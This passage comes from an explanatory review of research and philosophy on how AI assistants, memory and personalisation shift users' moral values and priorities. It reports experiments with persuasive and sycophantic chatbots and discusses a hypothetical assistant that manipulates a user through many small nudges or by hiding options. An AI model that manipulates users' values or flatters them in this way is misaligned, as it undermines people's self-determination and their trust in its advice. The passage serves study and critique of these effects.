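By the third dilemma, which involved no AI, the model groups' differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08 points, partly because the control group kept drifting towards personal focus. A separate measure tracked how far each group's values had moved from their starting position in any direction. The model groups were 0.36 to 0.41 points away after the conversation and still 0.22 to 0.24 points away after the third dilemma. That was only slightly further than the control group, which never had the conversation and was 0.17 points away by then.

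The cause of the shift is unclear. Rahman and colleagues suspect the models' own leanings, since earlier audits found that commercial models tend to express the values of rich Western societies, but the experiment didn't test this. The model groups also spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than the control group, so some of the effect could come from extra thinking. Because the control group also read AI-written text, the comparison shows only what a conversation adds to reading it.

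Participants' opinions of their model did not predict how far their values moved. The advice participants gave contained words and ideas from their own conversations, but it did not become more similar from one participant to another. Neither satisfaction surveys nor a check for uniform answers would have revealed the shift.

Even a temporary shift could matter to someone who makes a decision while it lasts. Suppose Alex discusses a promotion with her assistant and accepts it the same evening. Her priorities may return to normal by the weekend, but she will already have taken the new job. The shift could also distort her value profile. Rahman and colleagues warn that a profile compiled straight after a conversation may partly record priorities that the conversation made more prominent. If the assistant updated Alex's profile that evening, it could store a passing emphasis on success as a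 lasting value.

### Models that take a side

Earlier experiments used models that openly or covertly favoured one answer. In a 2023 study that Rahman and colleagues describe, people wrote with the help of a model biased towards one side of a debate, and afterwards reported attitudes that leaned the same way. In a later experiment by Williams-Ceci and others, cited in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even when the researchers had told them about the bias. Perhaps a warning helps people distrust an assistant's suggestions but not recognise which of their own later thoughts came from them.

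Attitudes on a public issue may be easier to change than moral judgements. Teng and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change moral judgements in 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four acts, the chatbot had instructions to change the participant's mind, so it argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven participants rated all the acts again about two weeks later.

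| Chatbot's aim | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgement (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient judgement (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues say that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the differences between the last two columns were not statistically significant. The evidence that the effects lasted is therefore stronger than the evidence that they grew.

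The size of the effect is hard to judge because the chatbot nearly always argued for a more moderate rating, and people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one next time anyway (regression to the mean). The neutral-chat average would not reveal this tendency, because it mixes high and low ratings, which shift in opposite directions. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out regression to the mean as an explanation. But participants in the neutral condition talked about pets, so the comparison still can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of discussing the case.

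It is also uncertain whether participants' values changed. Someone might accept a new excuse for the manager and still care about fairness as much as before. Participants' views on how much punishment each person deserved did not shift consistently. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants did not notice the influence. That is a reasonable guess, but asking participants directly what the chatbot was trying to do would have been a better test.

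These results are compatible with the rapid fading that Rahman and colleagues found. Teng and colleagues' chatbot argued for a conclusion about a particular act, and participants later judged the same act again, so they could remember the argument or their previous answer. Rahman and colleagues' participants moved on to a new dilemma and new questionnaire items, where remembering an earlier conclusion would have helped little. A conversation may therefore have a lasting effect on what someone thinks of a particular case but only a brief effect on their general priorities.

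### Value judgements in ordinary use

Experiments control what the assistant does, but they don't show how often people let it make their moral decisions. The January 2026 study *Who's in Charge?*, led by researchers at Anthropic, examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude models sorted and graded the conversations so the researchers did not have to read them.

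Among other things, the study graded "value judgment distortion potential", which it defines as users delegating moral judgements and their understanding of values to the AI, so that the AI's values could override their own. In a mild case, a user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on a question of values but keeps control of the decision. In a severe case, the user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude.

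Anthropic puts the rate at about 1 in 2,100 conversations for severe cases, 1 in 210 for moderate ones and 1 in 70 for mild ones. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 severe cases daily. These cases and related problems, such as distorted beliefs and delegated actions, were concentrated in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these problems.

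In the moderate and severe cases involving values, Claude most often judged someone's character, for instance by calling a user's partner manipulative. Users nearly always asked for these judgements and rarely disputed them, so these conversations poorly fit the usual picture of an AI pressing its values on a reluctant person.

The rates measure opportunities for influence, because a single transcript rarely shows what someone valued beforehand. The researchers also looked for signs that users had made judgements contrary to their own values, such as later expressions of regret, and found none in the main sample. This is weak evidence that such cases are rare, since people who regret a decision may never tell Claude about it, and people whose values have changed may have no regrets.

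To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgements received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average where there were signs that distortion had actually occurred. But those signs often included regret, so the researchers' method of identifying these cases would tend to select conversations with low ratings.

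Training on high user ratings could create the kind of influence incentive that Carroll and colleagues describe. The researchers tested this with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated up to 32 answers to each, and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. The share of selected answers that took over the user's judgement changed little as the number of generated answers increased. This reward model therefore neither encouraged the behaviour, as raw user ratings might, nor discouraged it.

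All kinds of potentially distorting conversations also became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, different people were rating it, or users had become more willing to discuss personal troubles.

### Five days with and without personalisation

Unlike these studies, a trial by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared a personalised assistant with an ordinary one. The 992 people who completed it spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five consecutive days talking with a chatbot about their relationships. The topics included what they valued most in a relationship and how to have a difficult conversation.

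The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. The control version kept nothing from one day to the next. The memory-based version received a summary of the previous days' conversations. The survey-based version received a written portrait of the person, drawn from a long questionnaire. Because the questionnaire included a short form of Schwartz's survey and a separate set of questions about moral concerns, the portrait was something close to a value profile.

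Most of the changes during the week appeared in all three groups. Participants felt closer to the chatbot each day and rated it as more competent and useful. Personalisation had no detectable effect on any of these trends. By the end, participants were also more accepting of people seeking advice, care and friendship from chatbots. Those with a personalised chatbot approved of seeking its advice slightly less than the control group did (d = 0.23 for the memory group and 0.16 for the survey group).

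Personalisation also made people less willing to act on the chatbot's advice at first. After the first session, the memory group scored 0.34 points lower than the control group on a seven-point scale, and the survey group scored 0.39 points lower. The survey group later partly caught up. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resist an assistant that seems to know them too soon. That cannot fully explain the memory group's reaction, because its chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. The two personalised versions also had longer instructions about how to tailor their answers, which may have made the advice less appealing.

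The form of personalisation mattered for some other outcomes. The rate at which people revealed personal details grew faster in the memory group than in the control group, although the memory group did not describe their conversations as more intimate. After five days, the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking other people for advice than before, whereas the survey group remained about as comfortable asking friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant that recalls yesterday's conversation may feel more like a confidant, and one that works from a questionnaire more like a machine, but they did not test this directly.

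The researchers also tested for over-reliance by asking participants to list possible uses for a paperclip, with suggestions from an AI, some of which were physically impossible. Neither kind of personalisation made people accept more of the impossible suggestions, though the memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible ones.

Akbulut and colleagues attribute most of the changes to repeated exposure. The trial supports exposure over personalisation as the explanation, but every participant used a chatbot, so it can't separate the effects of exposure from those of answering the same questions every day. It also can't show whether anyone's values changed, because participants completed the value questionnaires only before the trial. The survey group might have become more or less attached to the values in their portraits without any effect on the reported results.

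### A month with a chatbot that remembers

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a longer trial. They asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Only some participants had a version with access to their earlier chats. They also used activation steering to make the model more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning how much it expressed humour and emotion, claimed personal experiences and expressed interest in the user.

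Participants rated how well the model remembered them at 84 out of 100 when it had access to their earlier chats and 33 when it did not. Yet memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the model, or on their mental health. Memory did move them about 3 points on a 100-point scale towards seeing the AI as a friend instead of a tool, and about 4.5 points towards feeling that AI seems conscious.

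The model's manner had much larger effects. Relationship-seeking versions moved people 14 points towards seeing the AI as a friend, and the participants who used them were more upset when conversations ended. People rated these versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Even so, a month with a relationship-seeking model raised people's wish for future AI companionship by about 6 points compared with a month with a colder one. In a parallel trial, a single conversation had no detectable effect of this kind a month later.

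This is good evidence that repeated use can change what people want from AI, including in ways that one session would miss. But a wish for AI companionship is a preference, and someone could acquire it without changing their broader values, such as their view of loyalty or success, which the trial did not measure. The trial also shows how easily users can misjudge the source of an assistant's influence. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version thought it knew them considerably better.

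### Arguments tailored to the person

A profile could have a greater effect if the assistant used it to persuade. The evidence on this comes mainly from politics and marketing. Akbulut and colleagues describe a large experiment by Hackenburg and others (2025), in which AI models argued with people about political issues. Hackenburg and others used instructions, further training and a personalised reward model to make some models tailor their arguments to the person's demographics or initial opinion. Tailoring had only a small effect on persuasion compared with the effects of model size, training method and rhetorical strategy.

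Other studies found a clearer advantage. Matz and others (2024) found that messages ChatGPT matched to people's personality or political outlook were more persuasive than generic ones, and in some cases affected how much people would pay or donate. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and others in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had personal information about its opponent.

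These findings need not conflict, since tailoring can help while other factors help more. The kind of information used for tailoring may also matter. Demographic facts barely helped to fit advice to people's values in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's tests, so studies of arguments tailored to demographics may be a poor guide to what an assistant could do with a detailed value profile. An appeal to what Nora's aunt would have said about Tom might move Nora far more than one designed for women of her age, or it might strike her as manipulative. Studies that tailor arguments to demographics, personality or starting opinions can't show which.

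People don't accept everything an AI tells them. In an experiment by Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), cited by Akbulut and colleagues, people adopted an AI's moral advice less often when it came with poor reasons. This offers reassurance that people can resist bad arguments, but less reassurance that they can resist good ones that appeal selectively to their existing concerns.

### When memory makes an assistant agree

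Memory can also influence people when an assistant isn't trying to persuade them, by making it more inclined to agree with them. To test this, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students at US colleges use a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks. The students sent 90 messages on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without a student's chats or a memory profile based on them. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and another model checked whether the advice suggested that the person had done anything wrong.

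A memory profile increased excessively agreeable advice by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference to Llama 4 Scout, but that model became more agreeable when it had the full chats. Neither the profile nor the chats significantly changed GPT-5.1, so memory does not necessarily increase sycophancy.

Some of the increase in agreement had little to do with the user. Invented conversations that contained nothing about the student also made two of the models more agreeable, Llama 4 Scout by 15% and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9%. A long conversation may encourage agreement by itself, and a profile may add to it.

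Jain and colleagues separately measured whether explanations of political topics reflected the user's point of view. Students rated explanations that models wrote with and without access to their chats. The chats made the explanations more like the student's view only when the model had correctly inferred that view. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred the politics of 71% of students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. Mirroring may therefore become more common as models get better at inferring users' views.

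The effects of personalisation also seem to depend on the assistant's role. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models on advice, moral judgement and debate. Personalisation generally made the models more emotionally validating and deferential in tone. It also made them more likely to challenge the user's assumptions when they acted as advisers, but as social peers they gave up their position more often when the user objected. An assistant that both advises Nora and chats with her might therefore question her view of honesty when advising her, but drop its own view if she objects in a chat.

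Changing what the memory contains might reduce the extra sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* traced much of it to the step that extracts memories from chats, and proposes including the assistant's side of the conversation as well as the user's, or summarising the whole history. If Nora's assistant had once questioned whether her aunt was too blunt, a memory taken only from Nora's messages would include her admiration but not the assistant's doubt.

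These tests measure what models write, and most don't study the people who read it. Akbulut and colleagues cite two studies that did. Cheng and others (2026) found that sycophantic advice about interpersonal conflicts reduced people's intentions to behave considerately towards others. Ibrahim and others (2026) found that longer exposure to sycophantic AI made people less satisfied with human company. If Karim had fallen out with Tom and an assistant took Karim's side, he might still say that loyalty is important but be less likely to act on it by apologising.

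An assistant's agreement with its user may also help lock in the user's current values. A before-and-after comparison would not detect this, because the user's scores on a values questionnaire would stay the same. Researchers need to compare these users with similar people whose assistant has no memory.

### Measuring both over months

Akbulut and colleagues personalised the assistant but did not measure changes in values, which Rahman and colleagues measured only for an assistant that was not personalised. A trial that did both would randomly assign people to an assistant with memory, an assistant without memory, or no assistant. It would measure their values before the trial, several times during it, and some weeks after it ended.

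Such a trial would need to last for months because small effects could accumulate. With 50 people in each group, Rahman and colleagues could reliably detect only differences in personal focus of about 0.37 points or more between two models, so they could easily have missed a lasting effect of 0.05 points. If, for illustration, each conversation had an effect of that size and none of it faded, 20 conversations in the same direction would add up to a full point on the six-point scale. If half of the accumulated effect faded between conversations, the total would never exceed 0.1 points. A single session can't show which of these would happen.

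Averages could also hide the influence of personalisation. The commercial models in Rahman and colleagues' experiment all moved people in a similar direction, so the shift appeared in the group averages. A personalised assistant might make an ambitious user more ambitious and a devoted son more devoted, and these changes could cancel out in the average. Researchers would have to check whether each person had moved towards their own profile. For example, they could have the assistant emphasise a randomly chosen half of each user's stated values, then see whether those values became more important to the user relative to the other half.

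Even this would miss some changes in a person's idea of virtue, for example if months of conversation led Nora to adopt Karim's view of honesty. Researchers would have to ask her at the beginning and the end what an honest person should say to someone in Tom's position to notice such a change.

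## When a change of values is legitimate

Even if a trial of this kind established that Nora's assistant had led her to share Karim's view of honesty, it would not show whether anyone should object. She might have thought hard about what Tom wanted from her and concluded that Karim was right. Or the assistant might have praised her gentle drafts and ignored her frank ones until she no longer thought of being frank. She could give the same answers at the end of the trial in both cases.

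### Persuasion, nudging and manipulation

Influence, in the broadest sense, is any effect on what a person thinks, wants or does. The examples below show how an assistant might encourage Alex to visit her parents on Sunday.

| Kind of influence | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Gives reasons that the person can examine | The assistant points out that she hasn't seen her parents for six weeks |
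| Education | Improves the person's knowledge or ability to judge | It teaches her to track where her time goes, so that she can decide what to change |
| Nudging | Changes how the options appear but not what they are | It puts the visit at the top of her list of weekend plans |
| Manipulation | Gets round the person's judgement or exploits its weaknesses | It waits until she is exhausted, then tells her how lonely her mother must be |

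The definition of nudging follows Schubert (2015). Parmer adds in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* that nudges work by triggering a disposition to use a particular rule of thumb, such as taking the first item on a list. This explains why some people think nudges undermine good reasoning even when they leave every option open.

Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. Some say it must bypass reasoning, while others include trickery or pressure that works through reasoning. They also disagree about whether it must be intentional. If it must, an assistant that learned in training to exploit users' guilt might not count as manipulative, even though the user would be no better off.

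The advice system that Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested is hard to classify as persuasion, nudging or manipulation. It gave users reasons, which is persuasion, but it also chose which values to emphasise and had instructions not to name them. That selection is more like a nudge if users could easily find out about it and wouldn't mind, but closer to manipulation if the advice works only because they don't know about it.

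A harder case involves many small steps. Suppose Alex gives her career a weight of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and approves of any change of up to 0.05 from its current value. Her assistant raises the weight by 0.01 at a time, by suggesting that she take an evening course or miss a Sunday, always for a sensible reason. After 50 steps the weight is 0.9. She approved of every step, but at the start she would have rejected anything above 0.45. No single suggestion need be manipulative, so any objection has to be to the series as a whole.

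### The value change problem

Ammann, who writes on the philosophy of AI, calls the general difficulty the value change problem. In a 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann derives the problem from three premises: people's values can change, some changes are legitimate and others are not, and AI can increasingly affect how values change. Ammann concludes that developers must make sure AI neither causes illegitimate changes nor prevents legitimate ones.

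Ammann argues that adult values don't merely unfold from what is already present in childhood, because early leanings can develop in several directions. A child who hates violence may become a pacifist, or may come to want a strong state that keeps the peace. Adults' values change too. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which older people increasingly put emotionally meaningful relationships first. Ammann counts it as a change when someone replaces a value, adds one, or refines their understanding of one they already have. If Nora came to see honesty differently, she would be refining a value.

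To show that only some changes of values are legitimate, Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. One man finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks until he begins to enjoy it. A woman joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Since both end up with the same value, the difference in legitimacy must lie in how they acquired it. Ammann's criterion is self-determination. A change is more legitimate the more the person directs the process and can still slow, stop or redirect it. A third listener, who becomes obsessed after a recommender system keeps supplying jazz videos, falls in between.

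The premise about AI needs little defence, given the brief shift in priorities that Rahman and colleagues found after a single conversation.

An AI system can cause illegitimate change when making people easier to predict improves its performance. Ammann imagines an assistant that narrows a user's tastes until he always wants a burger and fries, which makes his orders easy to get right. Not every system will make people more predictable, because the change it encourages depends on its objective, as in Carroll and colleagues' examples. Clickbait can get a click today and make the person less predictable tomorrow, and a system rewarded for enthusiasm might do better with an erratic user who enjoys everything.

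The opposite failure is preventing legitimate change. Ammann draws on what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse, in which people express a value as a simple measure, then start to notice what the measure covers and overlook the rest. A student who aims for a high grade average, for example, may lose sight of curiosity. A value profile could have this effect on its user. If an assistant suggests hobbies that fit a man's recorded values, he may never come across the one that would have given him a new value. Ammann considers this a harm because freedom includes being able to shape one's own values, and because people have often been wrong about what matters.

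### Whether people have values they would never want changed

Some critics reject the first premise. They distinguish final values, which people hold for their own sake, from instrumental values, which serve something else. Someone who despises a group of people may meet a few of them, discover that he was wrong about them and start to care what happens to them. On this view his final value, that people should flourish, stayed the same, and he only learned that it applied to them too. The critics think we would not want our final values to change at all, so an assistant should find out what they are and protect them.

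Ammann replies that we can always invent a deeper value that stayed the same. If Garry comes to love poetry, we can say that he always valued pleasure and has found a new source of it. The same explanation would have worked if he had come to love boxing, so we can't use it to predict what he will care about next. It also leaves out most of what he now values, since a friend who called poetry "an effective way to get pleasure" would give him little reason to read any.

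The critics can accept this about Garry and still insist that some values are final. But one of them concedes that real people are too inconsistent to have fixed final values and often can't tell which of their values are instrumental. Nora could not easily say whether she values honesty for its own sake or because it keeps her friendships healthy. An assistant that protected her final values would have to guess which ones they were, and a wrong guess would lock in a value she had good reason to revise. The critics also say that final values include views about how other values should change. If so, we still need to know which ways of changing values are acceptable.

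### Consent beforehand

Getting a person's agreement in advance is one way to make influence acceptable. If Diana sets up her trainer's nudges in the morning, when she is rested, it would be odd to call them manipulation when they arrive that evening. Consent also helps explain why antidepressants are acceptable, even though they can change what people care about without giving them reasons.

People may not know what they are agreeing to when they accept a change of values. The philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences that are transformative in two ways. They teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise, and they change her point of view enough to revise her core preferences. *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman, 2015) quotes both definitions. Paul's main example is becoming a parent. Someone who doesn't want children may become devoted to a child once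 it arrives, and on Paul's view she cannot know beforehand what that will be like.

Several philosophers think Paul exaggerates this ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Harman argues that raising a much younger sibling provides some evidence of what parenthood is like, and Kind argues that someone with a good imagination can build on the experience of babysitting to imagine it. Other people's reports might also help, but Moss points out that they can mislead. Suppose half of all mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know which group she will be in can't simply assume that her own chance is 50%.

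These replies make consent more informed, but they work best for a single, identifiable event. Using an assistant is more like falling in love, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a gradual change. No single smile, coffee or dinner is transformative, but decades later the relationship may have changed a person in ways she could never have imagined. Most people don't regard this as a wrong done to them. So the fact that Alex would have rejected her final values at the start doesn't by itself make the way she reached them illegitimate. Her consent to each of the 50 steps isn't enough to make it legitimate either, because she never agreed to the overall change.

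Perhaps the present self should not be the only one that counts. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), suggests that someone facing a choice that will change her values should think of herself as a group of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for the group. The present self should give some weight to future selves because they will live with the decision, and perhaps to past selves if it now benefits from sacrifices they made.

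In an invented example, a woman's present self scores parenthood at 3 and staying child-free at 6. If she adopts, her future self will score parenthood at 11. If she doesn't, her future self will still score staying child-free at 6. Leaving out past selves, if her future self gets 30% of the weight, adoption scores 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 11 = 5.4, less than the 6 for staying child-free. If her future self gets 40%, adoption scores 6.2, which is more than 6. Pettigrew thinks the present self may count for somewhat more than the others but does not fix the weights, so either decision could be rational.

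That freedom suits a person choosing for herself. The same method is more troubling if an assistant uses it, because the assistant is not one of the selves and has no obvious right to set the weights. As in Bob's case, the assistant could also create a future self whose enthusiasm would outweigh any objection from the present one.

### Endorsement afterwards

People often judge influence by whether the person influenced is glad of it later. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses a version of this test for nudges, which should make people better off by their own judgement. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), he says the test is clearest when a nudge helps people get what they already wanted or overcome a lack of self-control. It is less clear when people would be content with either of two outcomes, or when the nudge itself produces the preference they later report.

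Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, whose health insurance depends on a default. She prefers whichever plan is the default, whether it is a cheap one with limited cover or a more generous one. Asking Mary whether she is satisfied would therefore support whichever default she got. Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, report that several critics consider such preferences a serious obstacle to justifying nudges.

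The same could happen to Alex. One assistant might encourage her to accept a promotion and another to turn it down. A year later she would be glad of either decision, because she would have built a life around it. Psychological studies cited in *Constructive Alignment* give this some support. They found that after people choose, they often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, mainly when their preferences were weak or uncertain beforehand. People are also most likely to ask for advice when their preferences are weak or uncertain. Paul and Sunstein (2025) likewise argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test has no unique answer for life-changing decisions, since people might be happy either way. They think a broader measure of welfare might sometimes settle the matter.

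Approval can also come from a lack of alternatives. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone forms it by adjusting to limited options, a sense unrelated to the adaptive preference modelling that assistants do. Jon Elster's example is the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and concludes that they are sour. Elster contrasts the fox, who doesn't decide to stop wanting the grapes, with someone who deliberately trains themselves to want less. Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to women in India who had come to accept low wages or violent husbands as a normal part of a woman's life, although their acceptance did not show that they had been treated well.

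An assistant can leave out options that its user is still free to choose. If Alex's assistant stops mentioning free Sundays, she may lose interest in visiting her parents and say that she is happy with her weekends. Nussbaum responds to adaptive preferences with a list of things that every person should be able to have and do, such as being safe from violence and getting an education. This list provides a standard that does not depend on what people have learned to accept. But Nussbaum meant it mainly as a basis for constitutional guarantees, and it offers little guidance on how often someone should see their parents.

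Regret is better evidence than approval of whether a change of values was legitimate. Derek hates being a poet even though his assistant had every opportunity to change his mind, so his complaint counts heavily against what it did. Approval would carry more weight if the person still approved after learning exactly how the change came about. Alex might well be angry if she discovered that her assistant had hidden her free Sundays. Converted Bob, however, might be grateful to the system for showing him what he now sees as the truth, so even informed approval can result from the influence it is supposed to justify.

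### A process open to reasons

Ammann's criterion avoids this problem because it depends on how the change happened. A closely related test is whether the process was open to reasons, meaning that the person could question the influence, get honest answers and change course if the answers were poor. Nora's change of values passes if she argued with her assistant about Tom and came to agree with it, but fails if the assistant's selective praise changed her without her noticing.

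Demanding a good reason for every step would rule out too many legitimate changes. The man who learned to love jazz could not have given a full reason at the start, and in Callard's account aspirants never can. People also don't come to love their children through argument. A better test is whether the person can reflect on what is happening and stop. Even that is sometimes too strict, because some worthwhile changes, such as becoming a parent, are hard to reverse.

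Schubert argues that nudges hardly compromise autonomy but may weaken people's agency, by which he means their ability to create themselves over time. This distinction helps with Alex's 50 small steps. She judged each step and could have refused any of them, but she had no chance to judge their overall direction because she did not know they had one. If the assistant had told her after ten steps that its advice had been moving her towards her career, and she had carried on, the change would be much easier to defend.

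On this test, the people who asked Claude for moral verdicts in Anthropic's study are a borderline case. They chose to ask and could have stopped at any time, which counts in favour of the process. The process was also open to objections, but they rarely disputed the answers.

### Comparison with life without the assistant

We could also ask what the person would have valued if she had never used the assistant. One of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared uses those values as its standard. Comparing them with Alex's current values would show the change produced by the 50 small steps, since Alex might have stayed near 0.4 without the assistant.

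But other things would influence a user's values even without an assistant. Alex's employer may praise people who work at weekends, and her friends may all be ambitious. If office gossip would have moved her to 0.9, an assistant that helped her stay at 0.4 by reminding her of her own earlier plans would appear to have interfered. The women Nussbaum described would have gone on accepting mistreatment if nobody had intervened. The comparison is therefore useful for measuring how much an assistant changed someone, but it doesn't show whether the change was good or came about fairly.

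### The constraints in Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran combine several of these tests. In Constructive Alignment, a system estimates the user's well-being and tries to improve it, but may use only policies that satisfy constraints on how it changes her. They propose five such constraints, which they call meta-preferences: inner coherence, reflective endorsement, bounded influence, epistemic integrity and empowerment under uncertainty.

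The constraints assume that preferences have four layers. On a Sunday morning Alex may want to stay in bed (a short-term want) and need to finish a report (an instrumental goal). She may also think of herself as a dependable daughter (identity) and care about the people close to her (an abstract value). The variable θₜ stands for all four layers at time t. Unlike Carroll and colleagues' θ, it excludes her beliefs, which have their own variable, bₜ. A trajectory, τ, is the whole history of the world, her preferences, her beliefs, the AI's actions and the interface's design up to a final time T.

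Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers:

J_coh(τ) = Σ γᵗ · D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh

D_coh measures how much the layers disagree about what to do in the situation sₜ (the state of the world and Alex's beliefs about it). The sum runs from time 0 to T. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and a lower value gives later conflict less weight. The tolerance ε_coh is the most conflict the system may allow.

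If each layer assigns a probability to every action, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is one possible measure of their conflict. In bits, it runs from 0 for two identical sets of probabilities to 1 for two that don't overlap. Suppose Alex's goals assign probability 0.9 to working on Sunday and 0.1 to visiting her parents, while her identity assigns them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is about 0.40. With γ = 1, ten such Sundays add up to 4.0, so the assistant would have to reduce the conflict if the tolerance were 2.5.

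The formula does not specify which layer should change. Kanwal and Tran discuss a person who works to support his family until the work begins to harm them, and they suggest revising the goal to fit the deeper commitment. But an assistant could also reduce the divergence to zero, and so satisfy the constraint, by changing Alex's identity to fit her goals. It could talk her out of the commitment that made her uncomfortable, so that she no longer thinks of herself as a daughter who turns up.

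Reflective endorsement looks back from the end of the trajectory:

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

D_refl is high if the person, judging by her preferences at time T, would have preferred a readily available alternative. The constraint protects Derek, who would much rather not have become a poet, but not Bob, who has no complaint once converted. Kanwal and Tran mention measuring endorsement over a period instead of at a single moment, which would help if the period included a time before Bob's conversion.

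Bounded influence has to deal with Bob and with the 50 small steps. Its formula for how far a person's preferences have moved from the baseline at time t is:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

Here π is the system's policy, π₀ the baseline policy, E the expected value and d a measure of distance. Δ(t) must never exceed a limit δ_max, and its sum over time must stay within a budget B. The formula measures Alex's distance from where she would be under the baseline, not from her position a moment earlier, so δ_max is stricter than the limit on the speed of change that Kanwal and Tran describe. If δ_max is 0.05 and she would have stayed at 0.4 under the baseline, steps of 0.01 away from 0.4 break the limit at the sixth step.

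The formula also fails to detect some changes because it compares averages. Suppose Alex would have stayed at 0.6 under the baseline, and an assistant has an even chance of moving her to 0.3 or to 0.9. Her expected position is still 0.6, so Δ is zero even though the assistant is certain to move her by 0.3. Comparing the full range of likely outcomes would reveal this change.

Epistemic integrity requires that the system not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. Kanwal and Tran found earlier that inaccurate folk theories influenced what students wanted from their education, and that correcting these theories changed what they wanted. The constraint does not cover moral disagreement, so it would stop an assistant from telling Nora that patients never want to hear a prognosis, but not from telling her that kindness matters more than frankness.

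Empowerment under uncertainty means that when the system is unsure what a person wants, it should keep her options open, including her ability to develop new values and beliefs, and avoid committing her to its best guess. If Alex's assistant can't tell whether she puts family or career first, it should not encourage her to sell her flat and move abroad. This is the only one of the five constraints that directly addresses the problem of preventing legitimate change, and the only one without its own formula.

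### Whether the constraints could be measured

The system cannot observe θₜ or bₜ, so it has to infer both from what a person says and does. Asking may also change the answer. *Constructive Alignment* cites the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the probabilities are identical. If the assistant chooses the wording, it can influence the measurement meant to constrain it.

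Factual accuracy is the easiest to test. If Alex thinks there is an 80% chance of losing her job unless she works weekends, a researcher can later calculate the forecast's Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if she loses her job, 0 if she keeps it). If she takes her weekends off and keeps her job, her score is 0.64. A forecast of 30% would have scored 0.09, where lower is better. This works for forecasts that can be checked within a reasonable time, but less well for a belief such as "my parents would understand".

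A company could measure bounded influence for groups by randomly giving some users an assistant without memory and comparing their values with everyone else's. Rahman and colleagues' groups of 50 were too small to detect a difference of 0.05 points. The number of people needed grows with the square of the precision, so detecting that difference would take about 2,700 per group, which is feasible for a company with hundreds of millions of users. The result would be an average, however. Nobody can observe the life Alex would have led without her assistant, so the company could not certify that it had stayed within the limit for her.

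The choice of baseline matters too. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor may be the right comparison for an educational system. They accept that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline where a person's existing path involves addiction or discrimination.

The remaining constraints are further from practical use. To measure coherence, researchers would need a separate measure of each layer, and the questionnaires that assistants' developers have tried cover mainly abstract values. To measure endorsement, they could ask people whether they are glad about how they have changed, but the answers would have the same weakness as Mary's satisfaction with her insurance. It would be better to record at the start which changes a person would welcome and which she would regret, then show her that record later. Alex could still decide that she had been wrong at the start, but she would know that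 she used to think differently.

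## Telling a change of heart from a lapse

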